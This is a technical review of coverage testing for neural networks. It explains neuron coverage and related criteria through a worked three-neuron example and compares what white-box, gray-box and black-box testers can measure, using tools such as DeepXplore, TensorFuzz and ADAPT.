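# Coverage testing of neural networks with and without access to gradients

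## What coverage testing measures and what access it needs

Coverage testing of neural networks measures how much of a trained network a set of test inputs has exercised. Its main idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers record which parts of a program their tests have run and then write new tests for the parts they missed. The first paper to apply this idea to neural networks appeared in 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject, the latest from April 2025.

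Most published coverage testing methods require access to the network's internals. A tester at the company that built the network can get this easily, but an outsider may have only a file packed into a phone app or a web service that returns outputs for given inputs. The measurements an outsider can make depend on how the owner releases the model.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that at least one test has run. Measuring it helps programmers find bugs that appear only under rare conditions. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that started coverage testing of neural networks, gives the example of a program that fails only if its input equals the hexadecimal number deadbeef. If inputs are 32-bit numbers, random testing hits that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage tool shows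 after a few tests that one branch has never run, and the programmer can then read the condition in the code and write an input that triggers it.

A neural network has almost no branches of this sort. It consists of layers of neurons, small units of arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. One common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which hold everything the network has learned. The code that does this arithmetic is much the same for every network, and every input runs nearly all of it. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code, so further tests could not raise code coverage, even though that input activated fewer than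 10% of the neurons.

Their substitute was neuron coverage. A neuron's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. The tester picks a threshold and counts a neuron as covered once at least one input in the test set pushes its activation above that threshold:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Guo and colleagues mention thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, while *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) describes the threshold as zero or slightly above. Researchers have since proposed dozens of other rules. Some are based on sections of each neuron's range, some on whole layers, and some on chains of neurons from one layer to the next. A *coverage criterion* is any rule for deciding which parts or behaviours of a model count as exercised.

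Testers use a coverage criterion to judge whether a test set is thorough enough, and also to create or choose tests. To create them, they alter existing inputs, keep the altered versions that raise coverage, and repeat. To choose them, they start from a large pool of unlabeled inputs and use coverage to pick the few worth labeling by hand. Both methods assume that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly.

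### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, three neurons and one output y:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 3)
- y = h1 - h2 + 2*h3

With the threshold at zero, three inputs give these activations:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

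A test set with only the first two inputs activates h1 and h2 but never h3, so its neuron coverage is 2/3. Adding the third input brings coverage to 3/3.

A tester who did not already know the third input could find it with a *gradient*, which is the list of rates at which a chosen output or neuron changes as each input value changes. The sum inside h3, before the ReLU, is x1 + x2 - 3. It rises by 1 for each unit added to either x1 or x2, so its gradient is (1, 1). At the input (1, 0), the sum is -2. Adding 1.5 times the gradient to that input gives (2.5, 1.5), where the sum is 1 and h3 is active. Any multiple greater than 1 would also activate h3.

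The tester's choice of gradient matters. The gradient of h3 at (1, 0) is (0, 0), because the ReLU is flat wherever its sum is negative, and a zero gradient gives no direction to move in. The gradient of the output y at the same point is (1, -1), and h3 contributes nothing to it. Moving by 1.5 times that gradient leads to (2.5, -1.5), where the sum inside h3 is still -2. In a real network, software computes gradients by working backward through the layers from the chosen number to the input, which requires the weights of every layer along the way.

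Coverage alone cannot show that an answer is wrong. The tester also needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether an answer is correct. Suppose the developers wanted this network to compute x1 - x2. The difference h1 - h2 always equals x1 - x2, so the network is right wherever x1 + x2 is 3 or less and wrong everywhere else. At (2.5, 1.5), it returns 3 instead of 1. A tester could run a million inputs where x1 + x2 is 3 or less and find no errors, but coverage would stay at 2/3 or below.

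Real tasks seldom have a formula that can serve as an oracle. Guo and colleagues define an inference error as a gap between the model's output and the expected result for a given task, and finding the expected result usually means paying people to label data. One cheaper oracle compares several models that do the same job. If one self-driving system steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. Another oracle compares a single model's outputs on two inputs that should produce the same output. Pei and colleagues show a road photograph for which a steering network correctly chose left, and a slightly darker copy for which it chose right and steered into the guard rail.

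A *failure* is one wrong answer, and a *fault* is the cause behind it. In the small network, the inputs (2.5, 1.5), (3, 1) and (10, 10) all produce failures because of the same fault, the term 2*h3. Nobody can point to the fault in a network with millions of weights, so testers usually estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures and counting the groups. A thousand failures in a test report may come from one fault. Pei and colleagues warn that searching only for disagreements between models might keep bringing up the same root cause.

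The analogy between neurons and statements is weaker than the name "coverage" suggests. A statement that has not run has no effect on the result, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, a neuron that counts as unactivated can still influence the prediction. With the threshold in the small network raised to 0.75, the input (0.5, 0) gives h1 an activation of 0.5. This produces the entire output of 0.5, yet coverage is zero. A threshold of zero solves this problem for ReLU neurons, because they output zero when unactivated, but not for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose negative outputs also feed into the next layer.

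Yuan and colleagues also object to treating each neuron as a unit. The outputs of neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together, and a single neuron rarely does a job that can be described separately. They would instead measure how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. This requires the same access as measuring individual neurons, because a layer's outputs are also activations.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box

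Guo and colleagues sort coverage criteria by the access they require. White-box criteria need full access to the model's structure and learned parameters, including weights and gradients. Gray-box criteria use partial internal information, in practice activations, without weights or gradients. Black-box criteria use only inputs and outputs.

Suppose three testers each run the small network on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The black-box tester sees the answers 1 and -1, both correct, and has no sign that anything remains to be tested. The gray-box tester sees that h3 was zero both times, which means a third of the network was inactive, but has to use trial and error to find an input that activates it. The white-box tester can read h3's weights and work out the direction in which to look for such an input, (1, 1).

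A complete testing method has a criterion, a way of producing inputs, and an oracle, which can need different levels of access. Measuring neuron coverage requires activations. Raising it by following gradients also requires the weights, but raising it by randomly altering inputs does not. An oracle that compares several models needs only their outputs, though the other models must be available. Some criteria require white-box access even for measurement. For example, measuring neuron path coverage involves finding which neurons mattered most to a decision and then counting the chains they form across layers. Yuan and colleagues note that, unlike the gray-box criteria before it, neuron path coverage needs weights and back-propagated gradients, and that this limits where it can be used.

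Authors use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Pei and colleagues call neuron coverage "the first whitebox testing metric", although it requires only activations and so fits the survey's gray-box level. The label probably reflects their tool, which uses gradients to generate inputs. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes models inside phone apps as black-box because users cannot obtain gradients from them, although it also explains that the weights and architecture can be read from the model file. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) uses "black-box" in the same sense. Guo and colleagues mention a looser usage, in which every neural network is a black box because its decision-making is opaque.

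Even the survey's black-box level covers two kinds of criteria that a tester may want to distinguish. Some score only how varied the inputs are, so the tester can compute them before querying the model. Others count how many different outputs the inputs produce, so the tester has to run the queries first. Using "black-box" only for the first kind would be a much stricter standard than the survey's. It is therefore safer to compare two papers by checking which numbers each method uses than by relying on the label.

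### What each form of release exposes

A *released model* is a trained model as its users receive it. Four forms cover most cases.

| Form of release | Weights | Activations | Gradients | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | yes | yes | yes | all output values |
| Compiled file on a device | readable, unless the developer has disguised them | readable with a debugging option or an edited file | no function supplied | all output values |
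| Service returning probabilities | no | no | no | the answer and its probabilities |
| Service returning a label or text | no | no | no | the answer alone |

Coverage is simplest to measure when the model's weights are open, because the user can load the model into a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which can return any activation and compute any gradient. But many criteria also use the training data to establish what is normal for each neuron, and this data may not come with the weights. For instance, k-multisection neuron coverage records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Without the training data, the tester has to substitute other inputs and accept a different range.

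Apps that run a model on the phone usually store it as a compiled file, in a compact format built for speed. The best-known runtime, the software that loads and runs such a file, is Google's LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), which uses .tflite files. Anyone can extract the file from an app with standard tools and use the published description of the format to convert it into readable text that lists the layers and their weights. According to two papers, Zhou et al. on attacks and Zhou et al. on obfuscation, the format offers no programming interface for gradients or intermediate outputs. The documentation supports this for gradients, but mostly not for intermediate outputs.

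The reference for TensorFlow's *tf.lite.Interpreter*, the Python version of the older interface, lists an option named experimental_preserve_all_tensors, which is off by default. With the option off, a request for an intermediate value may return nothing or an undefined number, because the runtime plans its memory in advance and may free the space that an earlier layer occupied. With the option on, the runtime keeps every intermediate value for inspection, but it stops using its default delegates, which hand parts of the computation to faster code or hardware.

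The same reference page is inconsistent, which may be why the belief has lasted. According to its entry for get_tensor, the function that reads values, the function cannot read intermediate results. A user in the developer forum thread *TFLite* found the option to keep these values but saw no way to fetch them. However, get_tensor can fetch them when the option is on. King (2021), in *How to save model's tensors after getting inference results to the original*, asked about saving such values on the TensorFlow Lite mailing list in April 2021. Jaesung Chung, a developer on the project, first answered that the runtime guarantees access only to inputs and outputs. Some hours later he posted a few lines of code that turn the option on, run the model and call get_tensor for every value in the network. King got an error because he had TensorFlow 2.4.1 and the option only arrived with 2.5. So the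 option was available before either of the two papers came out.

The option is still experimental, and because it switches off the default delegates, the tester measures a slightly different computation from the one that runs in the app. Another participant in King's thread read out the intermediate values of one 8-bit model under TensorFlow 2.5 and 2.6 and found that they differed slightly. The values differed again on a second computer with the same version. Chung suspected that the code for some operations had changed between versions, but had no explanation for the difference between computers. A small difference can move a neuron across a threshold, so testers should report the TensorFlow version and the machine they used with any coverage figure from a compiled model.

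A second route is to edit the model file, which needs no option. In the *TFLite* thread, a user converted the file to text, added the number of a hidden value to the list of the network's outputs, and converted the text back into a .tflite file. The runtime then returned the hidden value along with the usual output. The edit does not change the weights.

Neither LiteRT's Python reference nor its C++ reference, Google's *tflite::impl::Interpreter*, lists a function that computes gradients. LiteRT can train a model on the phone, which requires gradients, but according to Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT*, the developer has to write a training function and export it with the model. That function computes the gradients of the error with respect to the weights, applies them internally and returns only the error. A tester looking for new inputs needs gradients with respect to the input.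 A developer could presumably export a function for those in the same way, but has no reason to if the app only needs to recognise shoes.

Google now recommends a newer, more closed interface called CompiledModel and keeps the older Interpreter for backward compatibility. The functions in Google's *litert::CompiledModel* create and fill buffers for inputs and outputs and run the model, but none of them returns an intermediate value or a gradient, so the papers' description is accurate for this interface. Both interfaces load .tflite files, so a tester who has extracted the file from an app can still open it with Interpreter on a desktop computer, provided Interpreter supports the operations in it.

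An ordinary compiled file therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the three access levels. A tester can read its weights, which is more than gray-box access allows, but the file doesn't compute gradients. Since weights and structure together determine every gradient, a tester can try to convert the file back into a format that computes them. Developers can also make the file much harder to read. Zhou and colleagues built a tool that renames layers, hides parameters, and adds false connections and extra layers, then builds a matching version of the runtime that still computes the right answer. It uses about 20% more storage and adds almost no time. The extra layers would also make a neuron count unreliable, because the tester could not tell which neurons belong in the denominator.

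A tester who uses a model through a web service cannot see its weights or activations, only as much of its output as the provider returns. A classifier may return a probability for each class or only the name of the most likely class. For a language model, the equivalent of class probabilities is the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer.

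The small network shows what the tester loses when the service trims its output. Suppose the service returns only the sign of y. At (2.5, 1.5) the true difference is 1 and the network computes 3. Both are positive, and the failure disappears from view. At (1.5, 2.5) the true difference is -1 and the network computes 1, so the sign is wrong and the tester can catch it. With the full number, every input with x1 + x2 above 3 exposes the fault. With the sign alone, an input of that kind exposes it only if x2 is at least as large as x1 and exceeds it by no more than 2*(x1 + x2 - 3). (On the two edges of that region, one of the two numbers is exactly zero.)

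OpenAI's service has been moving toward returning text without log-probabilities. Developers can still request log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's interface reference. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs them to remove that request whenever reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before answering, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log-probabilities. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not support "none" either, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. If the same rule applies to them, the company's strongest public model returns only text. The rule also covers temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, so developers lose a common way to make answers more repeatable.

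The service also hides the text of the reasoning. It does report how many tokens the model used for it, and a black-box tester could record that count as a small extra piece of output.

Access of this kind can also change while a tester is relying on it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days before but were now failing. A second user tested four models and could not reproduce that failure. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token if the request had the right form, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. In a later post, a user reported that GPT-5.4 worked with twenty alternatives but GPT-5.4 mini failed on the same request.

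## The case for reading a network's activations

A tester who can read a network's activations but cannot compute gradients can still use most of the published coverage criteria. Guo and colleagues class 73.4% of the criteria in their survey as gray-box, 13.9% as white-box and 12.7% as black-box, which matches 58, 11 and 10 criteria out of 79. A tester without weights or gradients therefore loses 11 of the 79, and one who also lacks activations loses 69. A few of the 11 need only weights, so a tester who lacks only gradients loses fewer than 11. These figures cover published criteria, which may differ from the ones that work or that testers use.

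Advocates of reading activations think that outputs give a tester too little information. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, call it "superficial" to measure quality from outputs alone. The best argument for reading activations is that two inputs can produce the same output through different internal states. For example, the small network from the previous section, whose developers wanted x1 - x2, returns 1 on both (1, 0) and (1, 4), although the correct answer for (1, 4) is -3. Someone who sees only outputs has no reason to look twice at the second answer. But the activations are (1, 0, 0) for the first input and (0, 3, 2) for the second, so the second answer came from neurons that were idle on the first input. That may make it worth paying someone to check the answer, though it doesn't prove the answer is wrong.

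Some evidence from real networks also favors reading activations. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that runs each input twice, once unchanged and once slightly altered, for example by rotation or blurring. The method adds up how much the activations of the most sensitive neurons change, and picks the inputs with the largest totals for labeling. When it picked 5% of a pool of handwritten digits, a small network called LeNet-1 misclassified 81.8% of the picks, compared with 61.8% for DeepGini, a method that looks only at how unsure the final probabilities are, and 21.3% for random picks. Huang and colleagues attribute the lead over DeepGini to inputs on which the network is confident but wrong, such as those that set off a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training). That is plausible, but the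 comparison doesn't isolate this cause. Unlike DeepGini, their method also runs the network on an altered copy of each input, so part of the gain may come from that extra run, which a black-box tester could also make.

### Four ways to score activations

Plain neuron coverage fills up quickly. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, cite a finding that 25 random digit images bring it close to 100% on a digit classifier. Later criteria divide the same activations more finely. Suppose the developers trained the small network on (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 3), and the tester has three inputs:

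| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output y | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | -3 |

During training, h1 and h2 ranged from 0 to 3, and h3 was always 0.

Ma and colleagues introduced k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the tests reach. With k = 2, h1 and h2 each have one section from 0 to 1.5 and another from 1.5 to 3. The tests reach only the lower section of h1 but both sections of h2, so coverage is 3 out of 4 sections, or 75%. This count leaves out h3 because its range has no width to divide. The tester now knows to look for an input that pushes h1 above 1.5. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues set k to 1,000 and 10,000.

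Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range. Every neuron has two corner regions, one above its highest training value and one below its lowest:

neuron boundary coverage = (corner regions reached) / (2 × number of neurons)

Here h3 reaches 2, above its training maximum of 0, so boundary coverage is 1/6. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions and gives 1/3. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 3/6 in this network, because all three neurons reached zero in training and a ReLU never outputs less than zero.

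Ordinary test data rarely reaches the corner regions. On ResNet-50, a large image classifier, Ma and colleagues found that 5,000 photographs covered 43.0% of the sections at k = 1,000 but only 4.1% of the corner regions. Adding adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, raised corner-region coverage to as much as 11.5%. In the small network, both failures lie in a corner region, but only because the example places the fault outside the range covered in training. Ma and colleagues expect defects inside the normal range too.

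Top-k neuron coverage, which ignores ranges, is the share of all neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. With k = 1, the most active neuron is h1 for (1, 0), h3 for (3, 2) and h2 for (1, 4), so coverage is 3/3. Without the last input it would be 2/3. A related score counts the different combinations of top neurons across all layers, but it can be too easy to raise. On ResNet-50, the 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations, so almost every photograph raised the score.

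Surprise coverage, from Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compares a new input's whole list of activations, its activation trace, with the traces of the training data. The version for classifiers has three steps:

1. Find the nearest training trace to which the network gives the same class as the new input, and call the distance a.
2. Starting from that training trace, find the nearest one with a different class, and call the distance b.
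3. Divide a by b to get the surprise.

The sign of y gives the class. For (1, 0), the nearest positive training trace is (2, 0, 0), at distance 1. The negative trace nearest to (2, 0, 0) is (0, 2, 0), at distance 2.83, so the surprise is 1/2.83, or 0.35. For (3, 2), the surprise is 2.24/2.83, or 0.79. For (1, 4), which the network wrongly classifies as positive, it is 4.12/2.83, or 1.46.

The tester then divides the scale from zero to a chosen upper limit into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that the tests reach. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, the three inputs reach three buckets and coverage is 3/4. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 4), which had the same output, are two buckets apart. The scale needs a limit because surprise has no maximum. Kim and colleagues point out that a traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for a network that classifies animals but would be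 irrelevant as a test. For tasks without classes, such as choosing a steering angle, they estimate how densely the training traces lie around the new trace and use the negative logarithm of that density as the surprise.

Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should use the exact outputs of neurons instead of on/off states, and capture how neurons vary together, how a layer's outputs are distributed, and where those outputs are dense or sparse. It should also be able to draw on training data, run as matrix operations, update with little computation for each new input, and need no settings from the user. By their scoring, their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), meets all eight, and none of the earlier criteria they compared does. This result supports NLC less strongly than it seems to, because they wrote the requirements and the criterion together.

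NLC uses covariance, which is positive when two neurons tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. It is the average product of their distances from their own means. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output spreads. The three test inputs give:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.22 | -0.67 | -0.22 |
| h2 | -0.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
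| h3 | -0.22 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

For each layer, NLC adds up the absolute values in this table and divides by the square of the number of neurons, then sums the results over all layers. Here the total is 6.22, and dividing by 9 gives 0.69. The first two inputs alone would give 0.11. Running all three inputs a second time would not change the score, because the averages stay the same. New inputs can also lower the covariance, so Yuan and colleagues accept an update only if it raises the score.

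One experiment tested whether coverage criteria reward variety or just quantity by comparing 10,000 genuine test photographs with 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 of them. On a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, k-multisection coverage with k = 100 rose by 8.5 percentage points over the training data for the genuine photographs and by 28.4 points for the copies. NLC rose by 1.03 for the genuine photographs and 0.47 for the copies, so it correctly ranked the more varied set higher. This comparison doesn't show whether a more varied test set also reveals more faults.

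### The second kind of access: training data

| Criterion | Use of training data |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | needed for each neuron's range |
| Boundary and strong activation coverage | needed for each neuron's range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | none |
| Surprise coverage | needed for the traces |
| NLC | optional, as a starting point |

A tester who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot compute three of these scores as defined. This problem is common. Guo and colleagues tabulate 48 white-box and gray-box criteria for feedforward networks (those that pass data from input to output without loops), and 23 of these criteria use training inputs.

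Substitute data can change the score considerably. If the tester of the small network had only (2, 0) and (0, 2), the recorded range of h2 would end at 2. The activation of 3 on the input (1, 4) would then count as a corner case, and boundary coverage would double from 1/6 to 2/6 with the same network and the same tests. Two testers can compare their scores only if they used the same reference data.

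Some models don't have a finite set of training data. BigGAN, an image generator, takes random numbers as input, and the numbers it could have received in training are unlimited. Yuan and colleagues used a sample of 32,000 inputs in place of the training data and found that the scores of range-based and surprise criteria did not sensibly reflect how varied the test sets were.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, object to using activation ranges recorded on training data, even where that data is available. If the data is polluted or the training incomplete, the resulting behaviour counts as normal under those ranges, and a criterion built on them may miss the fault. Their alternative, DeepSensor, measures how much each neuron contributes to the change in the network's error when the input changes slightly, then searches for inputs that activate many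 high-contribution neurons. The search doesn't follow gradients, but DeepSensor measures a neuron's contribution by setting its activation to zero, so the tester must be able to change activations as well as read them.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Coverage-guided fuzzing is the name for the loop of altering inputs at random and keeping those that raise coverage. Odena and Goodfellow built TensorFuzz to do this with neural networks. It starts from a collection of at least one valid input and repeats these steps:

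1. Choose an input from the collection, favouring recent additions.
2. Alter it at random. For an image, add noise to the pixels, within a limit if the picture has to stay recognisable. For text, delete, add or replace a character.
3. Run the network on the altered input, and record its activations and whatever the oracle needs.
4. If the oracle finds a failure, save the input as a test case.
5. Find the nearest activations already on record. If they are further away than a set distance, add the input to the collection.

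Suppose the collection for the small network holds only (1, 0), with activations (1, 0, 0), and the distance threshold is 1. Changing the input to (1.3, 0.2) gives activations (1.1, 0, 0), only 0.1 away, so the fuzzer drops the new input. A larger change, to (2.5, 2), gives (0.5, 0, 1.5), at a distance of 1.58. The fuzzer keeps this input and alters it further, which takes the search into the region where h3 is active.

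Every step uses only forward passes, which run the network from input to output, so the fuzzer doesn't need gradients. It doesn't need the training data either, although Guo and colleagues list its criterion among those that use training inputs. It needs only a specification of valid inputs, such as the image size and the range of pixel values. In the survey's table of 36 fuzzing tools, 15 use gradients to alter inputs.

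Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with deliberately unsafe arithmetic that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result. No image in the dataset triggered this error. Their tool, TensorFuzz, found an image that did in all ten runs, while ten runs of random search, with 100,000 samples each, found none. Odena and Goodfellow doubt that gradients would have helped, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number". However, they planted the error themselves, and the network was small.

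Their second experiment is closer to testing a released model. Developers often shrink a model for phones by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Odena and Goodfellow cut a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer, guided only by the 32-bit version's activations, found disagreements on slightly altered copies of 70% of its starting images. Random search with the same number of alterations found no new disagreements. A tester who has the full version of a model can therefore search for errors in the compressed version without access to its activations.

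One remark in the same paper weakens the case for reading activations. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, or the layer just before them. Logits are outputs, so if a service returned them for every class, an outsider could run the logit version of the method without access to the network's internals.

### The cost of storing and comparing activations

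Surprise coverage needs the most time and storage of the four approaches, because it compares each new trace with those of the training data. For ResNet-50, Yuan and colleagues count 27,560 neurons and about a million training images. At four bytes per number, the traces would fill about 110 gigabytes. When they ran the distance-based version on one ImageNet test set, it took more than 12 hours, while less demanding criteria took minutes. Another version stores a covariance matrix over all neurons for each class, which would take about 3 terabytes for 1,000 classes. NLC needs only one matrix per layer. Kim and colleagues could not compute the density version over all neurons, so they used one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose output barely varied.

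Yuan and colleagues timed a smaller job, scoring 10,000 small photographs. Neuron coverage took 2.3 seconds, NLC took 4.4 and distance-based surprise coverage took 432.5. Slow code accounted for part of the running time that earlier papers reported. In the published implementations, tests spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage, and rewriting those calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

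Choosing tests takes more computation than scoring them. A program that picks inputs by coverage usually searches the whole pool for the input that adds the most coverage, then repeats the search for the next one, so the work grows with the square of the pool's size. Huang and colleagues report that selection by k-multisection coverage generally took several hours. Their method scores each input once and sorts the list, which took around ten seconds.

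Fuzzing also needs tuning, because the distance at which activations count as new has to suit the model. Yuan and colleagues found that a distance of 10 worked for a ResNet trained on small photographs. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the same distance made every input count as new, so they raised it a hundredfold.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as a neuron. Ma and colleagues count 52 in LeNet-1 and Huang and colleagues count 3,350, so a coverage percentage for that network means little unless the tester states the counting rule.

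## The case for using gradients and explanations

With a gradient, a tester can search for an input that activates an idle neuron without relying on trial and error, and the advantage grows with the size of the input. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A small random change to all of them typically moves the sum inside a neuron only about 1/388 as far as an equally large change along that neuron's gradient (388 is the square root of 150,528). For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, the ratio is 1/28. In both cases, half of the random changes move the sum the wrong way.

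Explanation methods estimate how much each neuron or pixel contributed to a decision, so a tester can concentrate on those that contributed most. Some methods need gradients and others need only weights and activations, which matters when the model comes as a compiled file.

### DeepXplore's joint objective

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around neuron coverage, tests several models of the same task together. It starts from an unlabeled input that all the models put in the same class, c. It then picks one model at random and changes the input to make this number as large as possible:

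objective = (sum of the other models' probabilities for c) - λ1 × (the chosen model's probability for c) + λ2 × (the output of one idle neuron)

Adding the other models' probabilities for class c keeps those models predicting c, while subtracting the chosen model's probability pushes it away from c. A larger λ1 strengthens that push. Disagreement between the models serves as the oracle, so the tester needs no labels. The neuron term raises the output of a randomly chosen neuron that no test has activated yet, and λ2 sets the term's weight.

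DeepXplore increases the objective by gradient ascent:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
2. Adjust the gradient so that the changed input stays realistic. For example, one rule changes every pixel by the same amount, which can only brighten or darken the picture. For Android apps, the tool may only add entries to the manifest (the file that lists an app's permissions and components), so the app keeps working.
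3. Add a multiple of the adjusted gradient to the input.
4. Run all the models. If they disagree, save the input and go on to the next one. Otherwise, repeat.

Suppose a tester compares the small network from the first section, which should compute x1 - x2, with a second model that does this correctly. The sign of the output gives the class. At (1, 1.5), both models return -0.5, so both choose the negative class. Let each model's score for that class be its output with the sign reversed, and set λ1 and λ2 to 1. As long as h3 is idle, the two models compute the same thing, so their terms cancel and only the neuron term moves the search from its starting point. The sum inside h3 has the gradient (1, 1), and half a step along it leads to (1.5, 2). There the correct model still returns -0.5, but the small network returns 0.5.

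The example uses the sum inside h3, but the formula uses the neuron's output. An inactive ReLU neuron's output has zero gradient, so an implementation that followed the formula exactly would get no direction from a single such neuron.

In 2017, Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 models, three for each of five tasks: recognizing digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. From 2,000 starting inputs per model, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made the models disagree, taking about a second per input on average on a laptop. Its tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly picked inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs. These results are good evidence that gradients raise coverage, which DeepXplore was built to do, but they don't show that the extra coverage revealed more faults.

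Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore on 2,000 digit images three times with the neuron term switched on and three times with it off. Switching it on raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argue that the remaining disagreements were more diverse because the altered images lay further from their starting images. But that distance measures how much the tool changed each image, and heavily changed images can still expose the same fault.

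DeepXplore needs at least two models and the gradients of all of them, and it cannot find an error that they all make. It also works less well when the models are nearly identical, as two successive releases might be. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two versions of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by a single image. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one after 257 steps on average.

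### ADAPT: learning which neurons to push

A randomly chosen inactive neuron may be a poor one to try to activate. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) presents ADAPT, a tool that learns which neurons to choose during testing. It works on a single model and starts from labeled images. In each round, it selects ten neurons, computes the gradient of the sum of their outputs, and moves the input along that gradient in three steps. It keeps an altered input if it increases coverage and stays close to the original.

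ADAPT describes every neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it lies in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are among the top 10%, and whether it has never been activated by a test. A selection strategy is a list of 29 numbers between -1 and 1, one for each feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has, and ADAPT computes the gradient from the ten neurons with the highest scores. If a strategy gives 0.9 to "last quarter", -0.4 to "never activated", and zero to every other feature, a neuron with both features scores 0.5.

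ADAPT begins with 100 random strategies and records what each one covers. It then selects 50 strategies from the latest 300 results that covered the most, jointly or individually. It builds new strategies by taking each number at random from one of two selected strategies and adding a little noise. On three of the four models that Lee and colleagues tested, ADAPT learned to favor neurons in the last quarter of the layers.

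Given an hour per starting photograph, ADAPT reached 67.8% neuron coverage on VGG-19, a large image classifier, while the next best tool reached 49.5%. The gain was much smaller for top-k coverage on ResNet-50, where ADAPT raised the score from 5.6% to 7.8% and no other tool passed 6%.

The same experiments contain the best evidence that gradients help to find failures. Lee and colleagues also ran TensorFuzz, the gradient-free fuzzer by Odena and Goodfellow, and it found no adversarial inputs in any of the eight combinations of model and coverage criterion. On LeNet-5 it made about 89,000 alterations per image, compared with ADAPT's 36,000. A baseline that followed the gradients of ten randomly chosen neurons found 225 adversarial inputs per image on the same model. Because the baseline chose its neurons at random, the gradient probably explains most of the difference.

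This doesn't prove that a tester without gradients must fail. TensorFuzz alters inputs at random and does not use the model's confidence to choose the next alteration. All the tools also had to keep their altered images very close to the originals, where random noise has little effect.

The experiments give less support to targeting neurons that no test has activated. With neuron coverage as the target, DeepXplore's rule for choosing such neurons found fewer adversarial inputs than random choice on all four models. A large set of adversarial inputs can also have little variety. One version of DLFuzz, an earlier gradient-based tool, targeted the neurons that fired most often. On LeNet-4, with top-k coverage as the target, it found about 21,600 adversarial inputs, but all of them came from one starting image and got the same wrong label. ADAPT found about 19,100 from 16 starting images, with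 48 different pairs of starting image and wrong label.

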